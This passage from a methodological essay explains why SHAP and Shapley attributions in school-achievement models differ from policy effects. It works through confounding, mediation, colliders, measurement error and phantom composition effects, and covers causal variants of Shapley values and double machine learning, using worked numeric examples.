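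Cho and Joseph (2026) make the same point in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, using a model in which one predictor has a coefficient of 0.001 and two others have coefficients of 1. The Shapley rule gives the weak predictor 20% of the variance because it correlates at 0.9 with a strong one. Cho and Joseph favour a proportional rule, which gives the weak predictor almost nothing. With two blocks, this rule divides the explained variance in proportion to the blocks' unique shares. In the invented case, schools would get 0.02/0.14 of 0.32, or about 0.05, instead of 0.11.

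The proportional rule depends heavily on the quantity that the data determine least well. If the two blocks together explained 0.31 instead of 0.32, the schools' share would be 0.026, and if they explained 0.33, it would be 0.062. The Shapley share would move only from 0.105 to 0.115. When the schools' unique share is small and the test set contains 30 of the 150 schools, the proportional share could easily double from one split to the next.

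The best reply to Verdinelli and Wasserman is that correlation distorts a share only if the analyst wanted it to reflect a coefficient. Owen and Prieur consider two variables that determine each other exactly. The outcome is then a function of either one alone, so giving them equal credit is reasonable whatever coefficients the formula contains. This is consistent with Reyero Lobo and colleagues' argument that the right definition of importance depends on the purpose. On this view, common variance reflects how families and schools go together in the population, and a measure of explained variance should include it. Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that averaging sometimes reduces the distortion. For example, when a predictor has a perfect copy, LOCO gives it zero importance but the Shapley rule gives it some. Verdinelli and Wasserman's correlation-free measure also has a drawback, because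 it relies on the model's predictions for combinations of values that hardly occur, as the marginal value function does.

This reply defends the Shapley share as a description of prediction, but it does not justify the equal split as an estimate of how much schools matter, because the data don't show that half of the common variance belongs to each group. An analyst who thinks family background shapes which school a child attends can defend entering family background first, but the report should state that causal assumption. *Decomposing the Coefficient of Determination in Multiple Regression* advises against dividing explained variance among correlated predictors at all, because it finds no unique way to do so.

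Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a way to use groups without dividing credit between them. The analyst starts with the predictor of interest, adds the predictor most correlated with it, then the next, and records at each step how much accuracy the model loses without the whole group. In the invented example, the loss is 0.005 without resources, 0.02 without resources and composition, and 0.32 when family background is also removed. The last increase shows how much of what schools might explain is also available from family background.

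The plainest summary for the ministry uses no averaging rule: "Family background alone accounts for 30% of the variation in scores, and school characteristics, including intake, for 20%. Together they account for 32%. We cannot tell from our data how to divide the 18 percentage points that overlap." The summary can then give the schools' Shapley share, 11%, alongside their share when intake counts as family background.

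## Why an attribution is not the effect of a policy

Suppose the ministry's analyst has a model that predicts as well as the data allow, a ranking that holds up when the model is refitted, and exact marginal SHAP values. If the model is linear, a school one unit above average on resources has a SHAP value for resources equal to the coefficient. But the minister's office asked for a policy effect, which is how much scores would change if someone deliberately changed a school's resources. The SHAP value and the policy effect can differ in size and even in sign because of how the data arose, and better computation cannot remove the difference.

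### Money that follows need

A confounder is a variable that influences both the predictor of interest and the outcome. Funding formulas create confounders by design, for example when a ministry gives more money to schools whose students need more support. Suppose the survey does not record need, an extra unit of resources raises scores by 5 points, an extra unit of need lowers them by 20, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. A school one unit above average on resources is then expected to be half a unit above average on need. Its expected score is 5 points higher because of the resources and 10 points lower because of the need, so a well-fitted model has a coefficient of −5 on resources.

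Where schools depend on local taxes, the correlation might be −0.5 instead, and the same sum gives 5 + 10 = 15. Extra money helps equally in both countries, but one SHAP chart suggests that it does harm and the other that it helps three times as much as it does.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues produced this reversal in a simulation of 10,000 subscription customers, described in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* in the shap documentation. Sales staff offered larger discounts to customers who needed the product less, and the data did not include need. A larger discount slightly raised the chance of renewal, but the SHAP values for discount in the fitted XGBoost model fell as the discount grew. Compensatory funding has the same structure, with more money going to more disadvantaged schools.

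Recording the confounder does not always solve the problem. In the same simulation, renewal depended only on how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded. The data included both, yet advertising, which had no effect on renewal, ranked among the top three predictors. XGBoost favours simple models, and the advertising column could substitute for the two real causes because it summarised both.

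School funding can be a summary of this kind. *The role of school composition in educational attainment* (Reiter and Steiner, 2026) uses an Austrian index of disadvantage that combines parents' education with the share of students who do not speak German in everyday life. Its designers divided it into seven levels so that authorities could direct extra resources to schools at the highest levels. If a country allotted teachers by such levels, the number of extra teachers would summarize a school's intake in one number. A tree ensemble could split on that number instead of on parents' education and language, and extra teachers would then appear to lower scores even though the model included both confounders.

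### What passes through the choice of school

A mediator is a variable through which a predictor affects the outcome. School composition may be a mediator for family background, because better-off parents can afford homes near schools with better-off pupils. Suppose each unit of family background directly adds 20 points to a child's score and each unit of school composition adds 30, and a family one unit better off typically enrols its child at a school whose composition is half a unit higher. Improving one family's circumstances by one unit before it chooses a school would raise the child's score by 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 points. A model that includes composition has a coefficient of 20 on family background, which is the part of the effect that does not pass through the school.

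A benefit paid to all families would have a third effect. If a quarter of the variance in family background lies between schools, school averages have a standard deviation of half a unit. Raising every family's background by a tenth of a unit would therefore raise every school's average by a fifth of a standard deviation. Scores would rise by 8 points, 2 directly and 6 through school composition. A family receiving the same help alone would gain 3.5 points. The SHAP value for family background corresponds to the 2-point direct effect.

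*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes the mistake of reading every coefficient in a model as the same kind of effect. The name refers to the table where medical papers usually print all the estimates from their main model. In the paper's example, researchers estimate how HIV infection affects the risk of stroke and adjust for smoking and age, which they treat as influences on infection. The coefficient on HIV is the total effect of infection. The coefficient on smoking leaves out any harm that smoking does by making infection more likely, and the coefficient on age leaves out any effect of age that works through smoking or infection. Many readers would take all three as total effects, since each estimate adjusts for the others.

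Readers are even more likely to interpret a SHAP bar chart this way, because it ranks all the predictors on one scale. If family background influences composition, and not the other way around, the bar for composition may reflect a total effect while the bar for family background reflects only part of one, so comparing their lengths means comparing different quantities.

Westreich and Greenland also show that the same model can give a valid estimate for one variable and misleading estimates for others. They add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke to the example. The estimate for HIV remains valid because the unmeasured cause is connected to infection only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. The estimate for smoking becomes confounded, and the estimate for age becomes biased because age and the unmeasured cause become related among people who smoke equally.

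The same thing can happen with school choice. Sciffer, Perry and McConney (2022), in *The substantiveness of socioeconomic school compositional effects in Australia*, point out that parents with high educational goals may seek out schools with good reputations, which tend to have better-off intakes. Suppose composition has no effect, family background adds 20 points per unit, and parents' ambition, which the survey does not record, adds 10. Ambition and family background are unrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the composition of the chosen school. A model with family background and composition then gives family background a coefficient of 16.7 and composition a coefficient of 6.7. The composition coefficient reflects the influence of ambition. The family background coefficient is 3.3 points too low because, among children at the same school, those from poorer families tend to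 have more ambitious parents.

Interactions need similar care. In the ministry's model, a unit of resources adds 4 points at a school with an average intake and 10 at a school one unit poorer. Even if both numbers are true effects, the intake need not be the reason for the difference. Poorer schools might have more recent immigrants, who gain most from extra language teaching. In that case, sending money to poorer schools would still be the better use of it, but changing a school's social mix without changing its number of immigrants would not change the effect of money. Westreich and Greenland distinguish variation in an effect *across* a variable from variation *caused by* it.

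### Confidence as a result of achievement

*Using machine learning to predict student mathematics performance* (Djekourmane, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the PISA 2022 results of 26,969 students in six East Asian education systems. The best model, an XGBoost ensemble, explained about 57% of the variance in mathematics scores. Self-efficacy in mathematics, students' belief that they can solve mathematical problems, had by far the largest SHAP values. Attitudes, behaviour and teaching outranked socioeconomic variables, and the paper recommends giving priority to building self-efficacy. But PISA tests and questions each student only once, so the data cannot show whether a student's confidence or skill came first.

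The same paper cites evidence that success in mathematics builds self-efficacy and that self-efficacy improves success. *Effects of School-Average Achievement on Individual Self-Concept and Achievement* (Dicke, Marsh and colleagues) also describes the influence as running both ways, citing two meta-analyses. If some of it runs from achievement to confidence, the bar for confidence is too long as a measure of its effect on achievement, and the other bars are affected as well.

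Suppose, as an extreme case, that confidence has no effect on scores. Scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. Family background has a standard deviation of one unit and adds 30 points per unit. Each 100 points of achievement adds half a unit of confidence, which also varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of one unit. Among students with the same family background, scores have a variance of 9,100, confidence has a variance of 1.23, and their covariance is 45.5. A linear model that predicts scores from both variables therefore has a coefficient on confidence of 45.5/1.23 = 37 points. Its coefficient on family background is about 24 instead of 30, because better-off students are more confident as a result of their higher scores. The mean absolute SHAP values are 33 points for confidence and 20 for family background, compared with 0 and 24 if the model used the true effects.

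If confidence raised scores by 10 points per unit, its coefficient in the model would be about 45. A programme that built confidence would then raise scores by less than a quarter of what the chart suggests. This may partly explain why attitudes outrank socioeconomic variables, since attitudes formed in response to achievement will almost certainly predict it well.

Confidence can distort the bar for school composition too. Dicke and colleagues report that students with the same achievement think less of their own ability when their schoolmates are stronger, which researchers call the big-fish-little-pond effect, and that this pattern appears in 122 of 123 PISA samples. Suppose a one-unit better intake lowers confidence by 0.2 units at a given level of achievement. Then a student at such a school who is as confident as a student elsewhere is probably better at mathematics. In the extreme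 case above, composition would get a coefficient of about 7 points without affecting scores.

### Noise in the measure of family background

The last of the four problems is measurement error. In the refitting example, noise in the principals' answers shortened the bar for resources. Noise in the measure of family background is a bigger problem, because that is usually the variable that makes comparisons between schools fair.

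The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects true differences. Suppose the survey measures family background with a reliability of 0.7. True family background adds 30 points per unit and has a correlation of 0.6 with school composition, which has no effect. The coefficients follow in four steps:

1. True family background has a variance of 1. If that is 70% of the variance of the measure, the noise has a variance of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43.
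2. Composition accounts for 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance in true family background. Among students at schools with the same intake, 0.64 remains.
3. Among these students, the share of the measured differences that is real is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.43) = 0.60. A gap of one unit on the measure therefore goes with 0.60 × 30 = 18 points.
4. At a school one unit above average on composition, students' true family background is 0.6 units above average, which raises their scores by 18 points. Their measured family background is also 0.6 units above average, but at 18 points per unit it accounts for only 10.8. The model assigns the remaining 7.2 points to composition.

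The noise affects composition much less, because averaging over 42 students reduces the noise variance from 0.43 to about 0.01. Composition is therefore a good indicator of the part of family background that the individual measure misses.

The general formula covers any other predictor that the survey measures well. Let β be the true effect of family background, γ the true effect of the other predictor, *r* their correlation and ρ the reliability. The model's coefficient on the other predictor is

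$$b = \gamma + \beta\,r\,(1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-r^2}{(1-r^2) + (1-\rho)/\rho}$$

where λ is the share calculated in the third step. For composition, this is 0 + 30 × 0.6 × 0.40 = 7.2.

Suppose that school resources truly add 5 points per unit and go mainly to poorer students, so that their correlation with family background is −0.5. With a reliability of 0.7, λ is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.43) = 0.64, and the coefficient on resources is 5 − 30 × 0.5 × 0.36, or about −0.5. Students at a school with an extra unit of resources score 10 points lower than average, 15 points lower because of their backgrounds and 5 higher because of the resources. The model attributes 9.5 of those 10 points to the noisy measure of background and the remaining 0.5 to resources, which makes resources look slightly harmful.

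In this example the sign changes once reliability falls below about 0.73. As with the principals' answers, neither a larger survey nor a more flexible model would correct the error. The ministry asked whether money for schools makes little difference, and here a useful programme would have almost no SHAP bar.

### The dispute over composition effects

The 7.2 points for a variable that does nothing are what education researchers call a phantom effect. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how many published composition effects are phantoms. *The effects of student composition on school outcomes* (Harker and Tymms, 2004) raised the problem with data from secondary schools in New Zealand and primary schools in England. Harker and Tymms wrote that as the individual measure becomes less reliable, the school average is "well placed to mop up unexplained variance at the school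 level".

Perry (2018), in *'Phantom' compositional effects in English school value-added measures*, tested how large the effect could be in real schools. Perry took the records of 535,829 English pupils in 3,017 schools and replaced each pupil's exam result at 16 with the result predicted from their score at 11, so that no school was better than any other. Perry then added random error to the scores at 11 and calculated how much progress each school's pupils seemed to make. Three sizes of error gave correlations of 0.97, 0.89 and 0.79 between the true and noisy scores.

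With the middle size of error, the 161 most selective schools in the simulation appeared to add 22.8 points per pupil, where 6 points equal one exam grade in one subject. The advantage of selective schools in the official figures for 2015 was about 25 points. Perry concludes that this advantage is probably largely or wholly spurious. The simulation shows that error of a plausible size could produce nearly all of it, but it doesn't show that error did, because the true error in the scores at age 11 is uncertain.

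Perry also found that adding a school's average score at 11 to the model removes much of the bias in the schools' results, which fits the worked example. A composition variable can improve predictions and make comparisons between schools fairer because it absorbs the error in the individual scores. For the same reason, its coefficient and SHAP value may not measure the effect of composition.

Other researchers have corrected for measurement error directly, using several test scores or questions for each student to estimate the true value the answers have in common. Dicke and colleagues did this with survey data on 14,985 American children followed from kindergarten to fifth grade. In the simple model, children at schools with higher average achievement went on to do better than equally able children elsewhere. After the correction for error and the addition of earlier scores and background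 variables, the estimated advantage fell slightly below zero.

*Peer Spillover and Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effects with SIMS80* (Televantou, Marsh and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed a 1980s survey that tested 13-year-olds in Canada, the United States and New Zealand at the beginning and end of a school year. It first reproduced a widely cited positive effect of classmates' achievement, which shrank or disappeared after correction for random error. An earlier study, *Phantom effects in school composition research* (Televantou, Marsh and colleagues, 2015), found a negative effect of school-average achievement in English primary schools even before correction, and a more negative one afterwards. Random error usually pushes such estimates upwards, so correcting for it tends to lower them.

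These studies concern the average *achievement* of a student's schoolmates. The evidence on average *family background*, the composition variable in most SHAP studies, is more divided. Perry reports that the Australian researcher Gary Marks found effects between 0.00 and 0.05 standard deviations among primary students in 2015 and called such effects "trivial". Sciffer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using the 2017 national tests of Australian students in grades five and nine, along with scores from two years earlier. They estimated that the difference between a low and a middle composition corresponds to 11% of average growth over two years in primary school and 31% in secondary school.

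Sciffer and colleagues tested whether the composition effect was a phantom caused by measurement error by adding random error to parents' education and occupation. When they increased the error to 70% of the variance, the composition effect rose by an average of 37% in ordinary models and fell by 8% in models that corrected for error. With no added error, the two kinds of model agreed to within about 0.002 standard deviations, and they conclude that measurement error did not inflate their results. This is good evidence about random error in the answers on education and occupation, but both kinds of model used the earlier test score without correcting it for error, and error in that score is the source of the phantom in Perry's simulation. The correction also relies on the four answers having different errors, so it would miss anything about family circumstances that none of them covers.

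The headline effects also look larger than they are. Paths from composition to growth average 0.32 standard deviations in grade five and 0.48 in grade nine, but the coefficients in the error simulation, expressed relative to the total variation in students' scores, are all below 0.18. The larger figures are probably relative to the variation between schools, which is much smaller. The 31% for secondary schools is high partly because students' scores grow less at that age.

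Much of the remaining disagreement is about confounding and mediation. Schools' average family background and average prior achievement are closely correlated, and when a model contains both, the estimated effect of average family background is often close to zero. Critics conclude that schools' academic intake is the real influence. Sciffer and colleagues treat academic intake as a mediator, because social segregation sorts stronger students into better-off schools, and they count everything that passes through it as an effect of social composition. The correlations are consistent with both accounts. In *The substantiveness of school socioeconomic compositional effects*, a reply to Marks, Sciffer (2024) accepts that research has not settled how the two kinds of composition are related.

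Controlling for earlier scores may also make the estimated effect of school composition too low. An Australian student's grade three score already reflects several years at the same school, so a model of growth from grade three to grade five leaves out whatever effect the school's composition had by grade three. Another approach follows the same students as the composition of their schools changes. In *Appropriate modelling of school compositional effects*, Sciffer, Perry and McConney object that such models discard most of the variation in composition, because a school's intake changes little from year to year.

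Those who think school composition has a real effect also point to comparisons between countries. Sciffer and colleagues cite J. Douglas Willms, who found in 2010 that countries with more socially segregated schools tend to have lower PISA scores. This evidence is indirect, because segregation can lower the national average only if poorer students lose more from it than richer students gain. If composition added the same number of points per unit for everyone, moving students between schools would leave the average unchanged, since every gain in one school's intake is a loss in another's. The Australian data show some sign of a larger effect on poorer students. Low-status students were 2.05 times as likely to reach the minimum standards in schools with high rather than low composition, compared with 1.30 times for high-status students. These are raw figures, though, and may reflect which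 poorer families get their children into high-composition schools.

In a recent study, Reiter and Steiner followed 79,852 Austrian students through official registers. Students from socially disadvantaged lower secondary schools were less likely to qualify for university and more likely to leave education early, even after the researchers accounted for prior achievement, school type and family background. The association was stronger for students from poorer families. Reiter and Steiner state that their analysis does not support causal conclusions.

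Ghimire, in *Understanding disparities*, analysed 4,552 American students in PISA 2022 and found that the school average of parental education mattered about 3.7 times as much as differences between students within a school. In the worked example, with a reliability of 0.7, noise alone would make the slope between schools 30 points and the slope within schools 18, a ratio of at most 1.7. Noise alone could produce a ratio of 3.7 only if the reliability were below 0.4. That is possible for parental education, which captures only part of family background, but the sorting of students by ability is a likelier reason for much of the gap. PISA has no earlier scores to check this, and Televantou and colleagues note that single-wave surveys like it cannot test whether stronger classmates raise achievement.

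This evidence weighs against large effects of schoolmates' achievement but leaves a small effect of social composition quite possible. A SHAP chart from PISA data cannot add much to this evidence. The models in the dispute are mostly regressions, but a tree ensemble trained on the same variables learns the same associations, including the spurious ones. If school composition has the longest bar, the analyst can say that it predicts scores well and that part of the bar's length probably comes from noise and sorting.

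### When a marginal SHAP value does equal an effect

Seven conditions together are enough to make a marginal SHAP value a causal effect:

- No variable missing from the model influences both the predictor and the outcome.
- The model contains nothing that the predictor influences.
- The outcome does not influence the predictor.
- The data measure the predictor and its confounders almost without error.
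- The model has learned the true relationship, including for the combinations of values that the marginal function fills in.
- The predictor does not interact with others in the model.
- Changing the predictor for one student or school does not affect the others.

Even when these conditions hold, the effect is unusual. A school's SHAP value for resources is the average change in scores from giving it its present resources instead of those of a randomly drawn school. In a linear model, a school with average resources therefore has a SHAP value of zero, however strongly resources affect scores. To find the effect of an extra unit, the analyst has to compare schools with different resources and divide the difference in their SHAP values by the difference in their resources. These values are usually called "interventional" because the method changes the model's inputs, which does not ensure that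 any of the conditions hold.

When predictors interact, SHAP divides the interaction's points between them, so a predictor's SHAP value can differ from how much the prediction would change if that predictor changed. In the first worked case, the student's SHAP value for resources was +7, but taking the extra resources away would lower the prediction by 10 points.

In the simulation by Dillon and colleagues, one predictor, the state of the regional economy, came close to meeting the conditions. It was unrelated to every other variable, measured or unmeasured, and its SHAP values followed its true effect well. They note that such independence is rare unless the data contain an experiment. If the ministry had assigned extra teachers to schools by lottery, the SHAP values for extra teachers could be read as effects, as long as the model left out anything the teachers might have changed, such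 as attendance or students' confidence. The SHAP values for family background and school composition in the same model would still be associations.

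## Using causal assumptions and direct estimates of effects

Survey data rarely meet the conditions under which a SHAP value equals a causal effect, so an analyst who wants to advise on policy has to add assumptions about which variables influence which others. The analyst can build those assumptions into the Shapley calculation, or skip attribution and estimate the effect of a single policy variable. Both approaches start from a causal graph.

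### Drawing the graph

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever changing the first would directly change the second. The ministry's analyst can draw one in four steps:

1. List the variables, including influences that the survey did not record, such as parents' ambition and students' need for extra support.
2. Use timing. Parents' education comes before the choice of school, and the test comes last.
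3. Use the rules. If a funding formula pays more to schools with poorer intakes, composition influences resources.
4. Give a reason for every missing arrow. Leaving an arrow out assumes no direct influence at all, which is a stronger claim than drawing it.

*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) describes three patterns that make up any causal graph. In a chain, such as family background → composition → achievement, holding the middle variable fixed blocks the influence passing through it. In a fork, one variable influences two others, as when composition affects both resources and achievement, and holding the shared cause fixed removes the false association between them. In a collider, two variables influence a third, and holding the third fixed creates a false association between them.

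Most arrows in the ministry's graph are easy to defend. Family background influences composition, because parents choose schools, and family background, composition and resources may all influence achievement. The direction of the arrow between composition and resources is harder to defend. Where schools depend on local taxes, a better-off intake brings in more money. But parents also seek out well-equipped schools, so resources may shape the intake.

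In an earlier example, schools' average scores equalled 10 points times composition plus 25 points times resources, and the two predictors had a correlation of 0.8. The total effect of a one-unit change in either predictor depends on whether composition affects resources or resources affect composition.

| Change to one school | If composition influences resources | If resources influence composition |
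|---|---|---|
| Composition rises by one unit | +30 | +10 |
| Resources rise by one unit | +25 | +33 |

If composition influences resources, a better-off intake adds 10 points directly and another 20 by raising resources by 0.8 units, so composition has the larger total effect. If resources influence composition, better resources add 25 points directly and another 8 by attracting a better-off intake, so resources have the larger total effect.

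The two graphs also require different regressions. If the intake shapes resources, the analyst has to hold composition fixed to estimate the effect of resources, which gives 25. If resources shape the intake, holding composition fixed would remove part of the effect, so the regression should leave it out, which gives 33. Both graphs fit these data equally well, so a larger survey could not show which is right, but records of how intakes changed after past funding changes might. Zapata Gonzalez accepts that nobody can confirm a causal graph in practice, but argues for using one because it makes explicit the assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. An analyst with two defensible graphs should report both estimates.

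### Asymmetric Shapley values

Ordinary SHAP averages over every order in which the predictors could be added. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep only the orders in which known causes are added before their effects. The shares still add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and a predictor that changes nothing still gets zero, but predictors that make the same difference no longer have to get equal shares. The method doesn't need a complete causal graph, because each known causal link rules out some orders.

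The method uses the conditional value function. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) agree with this choice in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, because an analyst who accounts for the direction of an influence should also account for the correlation it produces.

In the running example, the model ignores resources, and a school one unit below average on both predictors has conditional SHAP values of −18 for composition and −12 for resources. These values are averages over the two orders in which the predictors can be added. If we assume composition comes before resources, only one order remains, and the values are −30 for composition and 0 for resources. The opposite order gives −6 for composition and −24 for resources.

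In the ministry's model, which has three predictors, the prediction for the student from the earlier sections (family background −1, composition −1, resources +1) is 42.4 points below average.

| Method | Family background | School composition | School resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −20.0 | −28.2 | +5.8 |
| Conditional | −20.5 | −20.6 | −1.4 |
| Asymmetric, composition before resources | −18.1 | −30.3 | +6.0 |
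| Asymmetric, family background before composition before resources | −34.2 | −14.2 | +6.0 |

Placing composition before resources removes the puzzling negative value for resources. The funding formula would typically give a school with this intake resources of +0.4. This school has +1, and each extra unit adds 10 points there, so resources get a value of +6 points. That value reflects only the resources beyond what the intake predicts, not the effect of all the school's resources. Placing family background first nearly doubles its value, because it then also includes the effect of the kind of school that such a student typically attends.

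Frye, Rowat and Feige applied asymmetric Shapley values to a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight predictors in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The assumed order can also change which predictor ranks higher. In a simulation by van de Wiel and colleagues, a cause was half as important as its mediator under ordinary Shapley shares of *R*² and twice as important under asymmetric ones.

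Frye, Rowat and Feige warn that incorrect causal information would cancel the method's benefits. Even an arrow that carries no influence can change the values. In the first worked case, where the predictors were independent, the values for composition and resources were −27 and +7. Adding an arrow from composition to resources would change them to −30 and +10, because resources would then get all six points of the interaction. Heskes and colleagues point out this instability in *Causal Shapley Values*.

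### Causal Shapley values and Shapley Flow

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Here $do$ means setting a school's real characteristics, not just the model's inputs. If composition influences resources, setting a school's composition also changes the resources it is likely to have, but setting its resources does not change its composition. The paper compares the methods on a linear model that ignores one of two correlated predictors, as the model in the running example does. For the school one unit below average on both, the paper's formulas give resources the credit shown below, and composition gets the rest of the −30 points.

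| Relationship between composition and resources | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition influences resources | 0 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Resources influence composition | 0 | −12 | −24 | −12 |
| Something else influences both | 0 | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

The third row shows how the causal method differs from the asymmetric one. If neighbourhood wealth determines both intake and resources, changing a school's resources would not change its intake or its prediction. The conditional and asymmetric methods still give resources 12 of the 30 points.

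The analyst needs a partial causal order of the predictors and, for any group without an order, must state whether a common cause or mutual influence explains the correlation. Heskes and colleagues tried the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., placing season before weather. They compared an October day and a December day that both had temperatures of about 13 degrees and similar predictions. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, while asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season. Causal values gave credit to both season and temperature, so the mild December day got a different explanation from the cool October one.

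Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that any method that credits variables must either ignore indirect influence or take credit from one variable to give it to another. They credit the arrows. Suppose the model has the true formula, 10 points for composition and 25 for resources, and composition influences resources. For the school at −1 on both, the credit is:

- composition → prediction: −10
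- composition → resources: −20
- other influences on resources → resources: −5
- resources → prediction: −25

The credit flowing into resources, −20 and −5, equals the −25 flowing out. The diagram contains the values from both charts. The arrows into the prediction show the marginal SHAP values, −10 for composition and −25 for resources. The arrows leaving each starting point add up to its asymmetric value, −30 for composition and −5 for the other influences on resources.

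The method needs a complete graph and a fitted function for every variable that has a cause. If the arrow runs from resources to composition instead, the credit starting at resources changes from −5 to −33, while the credit on the two arrows into the prediction stays the same. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg tested linear models and found no error in the direct or indirect effects, but they measured error against the same graph the method used. They call their graph for a health survey of 9,932 people an oversimplification.

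None of these methods can correct a confounded association that the model has learned. In the earlier example where funding followed unrecorded need, each unit of resources actually added 5 points, but the fitted model's coefficient was −5. Asymmetric values, causal Shapley values and Shapley Flow all divide that model's predictions, so they all start from that −5 coefficient. The "something else influences both" option accounts for common causes of two predictors, but not of a predictor and the outcome.

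### When the outcome influences a predictor

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, study another kind of false credit, which comes from colliders. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + random noise

About 15% of patients have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, but both raise the glucose reading, so glucose is a collider. For a patient with a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after a carbohydrate intake of 20, 21% after 60, and close to zero after 100, because a larger breakfast makes a high reading more likely without diabetes.

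The model is right to use breakfast in this way, but ordinary Shapley values then give a carbohydrate-rich breakfast a negative value, as if it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe distinguish the predictor under study from its context, the other predictors already known. They observe the predictor but set the context by intervention:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

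The method averages this over all contexts *S* with the usual Shapley weights. Setting a patient's glucose reading by intervention gives no information about diabetes or breakfast, so the carbohydrates get exactly zero credit. When glucose is the predictor under study, breakfast still helps to interpret the reading, and glucose gets the credit. In a further simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and the new values reversed this.

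In the breakfast example, causal Shapley values still gave carbohydrates a negative value, because they explain the model, which does use breakfast. A modified version of asymmetric values gave carbohydrates zero. However, when a predictor and the outcome are linked through a mediator, that version credits the predictor if it influences the outcome, but not if the outcome influences it.

Survey data contain similar colliders. In the earlier case, a student's achievement raised confidence and a stronger intake lowered it, so a model that included confidence credited composition with about 7 spurious points. Treating confidence as context set by intervention would remove this distortion. Composition would still get some credit for its correlation with family advantage, because the method observes the predictor under study rather than setting it. The values therefore measure how informative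 a predictor is, without the false associations that colliders create, but they do not measure policy effects.

The method requires a known causal graph with no hidden confounders, and its values do not in general add up to the prediction. It also needs two fitted models for every predictor in every context. With eight predictors, there are 1,024 pairs of predictor and context.

### Estimating one effect with double machine learning

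A ministry that wants to know about money does not need credit for thirty predictors. It needs one number, the effect of spending, and for that number the analyst only has to get the part of the graph around spending right. Double machine learning is a method for this. Dillon and colleagues apply it to their simulated subscription company in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the variable of interest, such as advertising, from the possible confounders.
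2. Train a second model to predict the outcome, renewal, from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of the variable of interest.

The earlier funding example shows why this works. An extra unit of resources adds 5 points, an extra unit of need lowers scores by 20, and resources and need correlate at 0.5. Suppose that the survey does record need. A school one unit above average on both scores 15 points below average. Schools with the same need have, on average, resources 0.5 units above the overall average and scores 17.5 points below it. This school has 0.5 more units of resources than those schools average and scores 2.5 points higher, which gives the true effect of 5 points per unit.

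The table shows how the approach fares on five of the company's variables.

| Variable | True effect on renewal | Problem for the predictive model | What recovers the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | Positive | None, since it is independent of the rest | The predictive model itself |
| Advertising | None | It stands in for product use and recent upgrades | Double machine learning |
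| Sales calls | Positive | Part of the effect passes through other customer contacts | Leaving those contacts out |
| Discount | Slightly positive | Unrecorded need for the product | An experiment or other source of randomness |
| Bug reports | None | Unrecorded need and unrecorded bugs | An experiment or other source of randomness |

The method found no evidence that advertising had an effect (a P-value of 0.85). It estimated a large negative effect for the discount, even after controlling for every other recorded variable. An analyst could not tell from the output that the estimate for advertising is right and the one for the discount is wrong. That depends on whether the data include every confounder, which an analyst can determine only by knowing how the company sets discounts.

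Dillon and colleagues advise controlling for a variable when in doubt, arguing that controlling for too much tends to hide an effect, while controlling for too little tends to produce a false one. This advice is sensible when the analyst is unsure whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. It fails for colliders, as the breakfast example shows. An analyst studying school spending should therefore leave out anything that achievement might influence, including students' confidence.

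Each prediction has to come from a model that was not trained on that case (Rehill and Biddle, 2024, *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning*). With survey data, that means keeping whole schools out of the training set. The method also needs resources to vary among schools with the same confounder values. If a formula fixes each school's funding exactly, step 1 predicts it perfectly and leaves no variation for step 3. If funding varies only because some principals are better at winning grants, the remaining variation may reflect the principal's ability.

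When data on the confounders are unavailable, the analyst needs variation in funding that is unrelated to them. Dillon and colleagues mention comparing groups before and after a staggered change, or cases just above and below a sharp cut-off. A formula that pays extra above a fixed level of disadvantage creates such a cut-off, and schools just above and below it are nearly alike except for the money.

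### What experiments and spending studies find

In the late 1980s, Tennessee ran the best-known experiment on school resources. It randomly assigned more than 11,000 children, from kindergarten to third grade, to small classes of 13 to 17 students or regular classes of 22 to 25. It assigned them within each school, so the two groups had the same intake, buildings and neighbourhood. The usual estimate is that small classes raised test scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, or 20 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 100.

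The Shanker Institute's *Does Money Matter in Education* concludes that smaller classes and better staffing improve outcomes in the short or long term. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that class-size studies differ substantially between settings and that many are imprecise.

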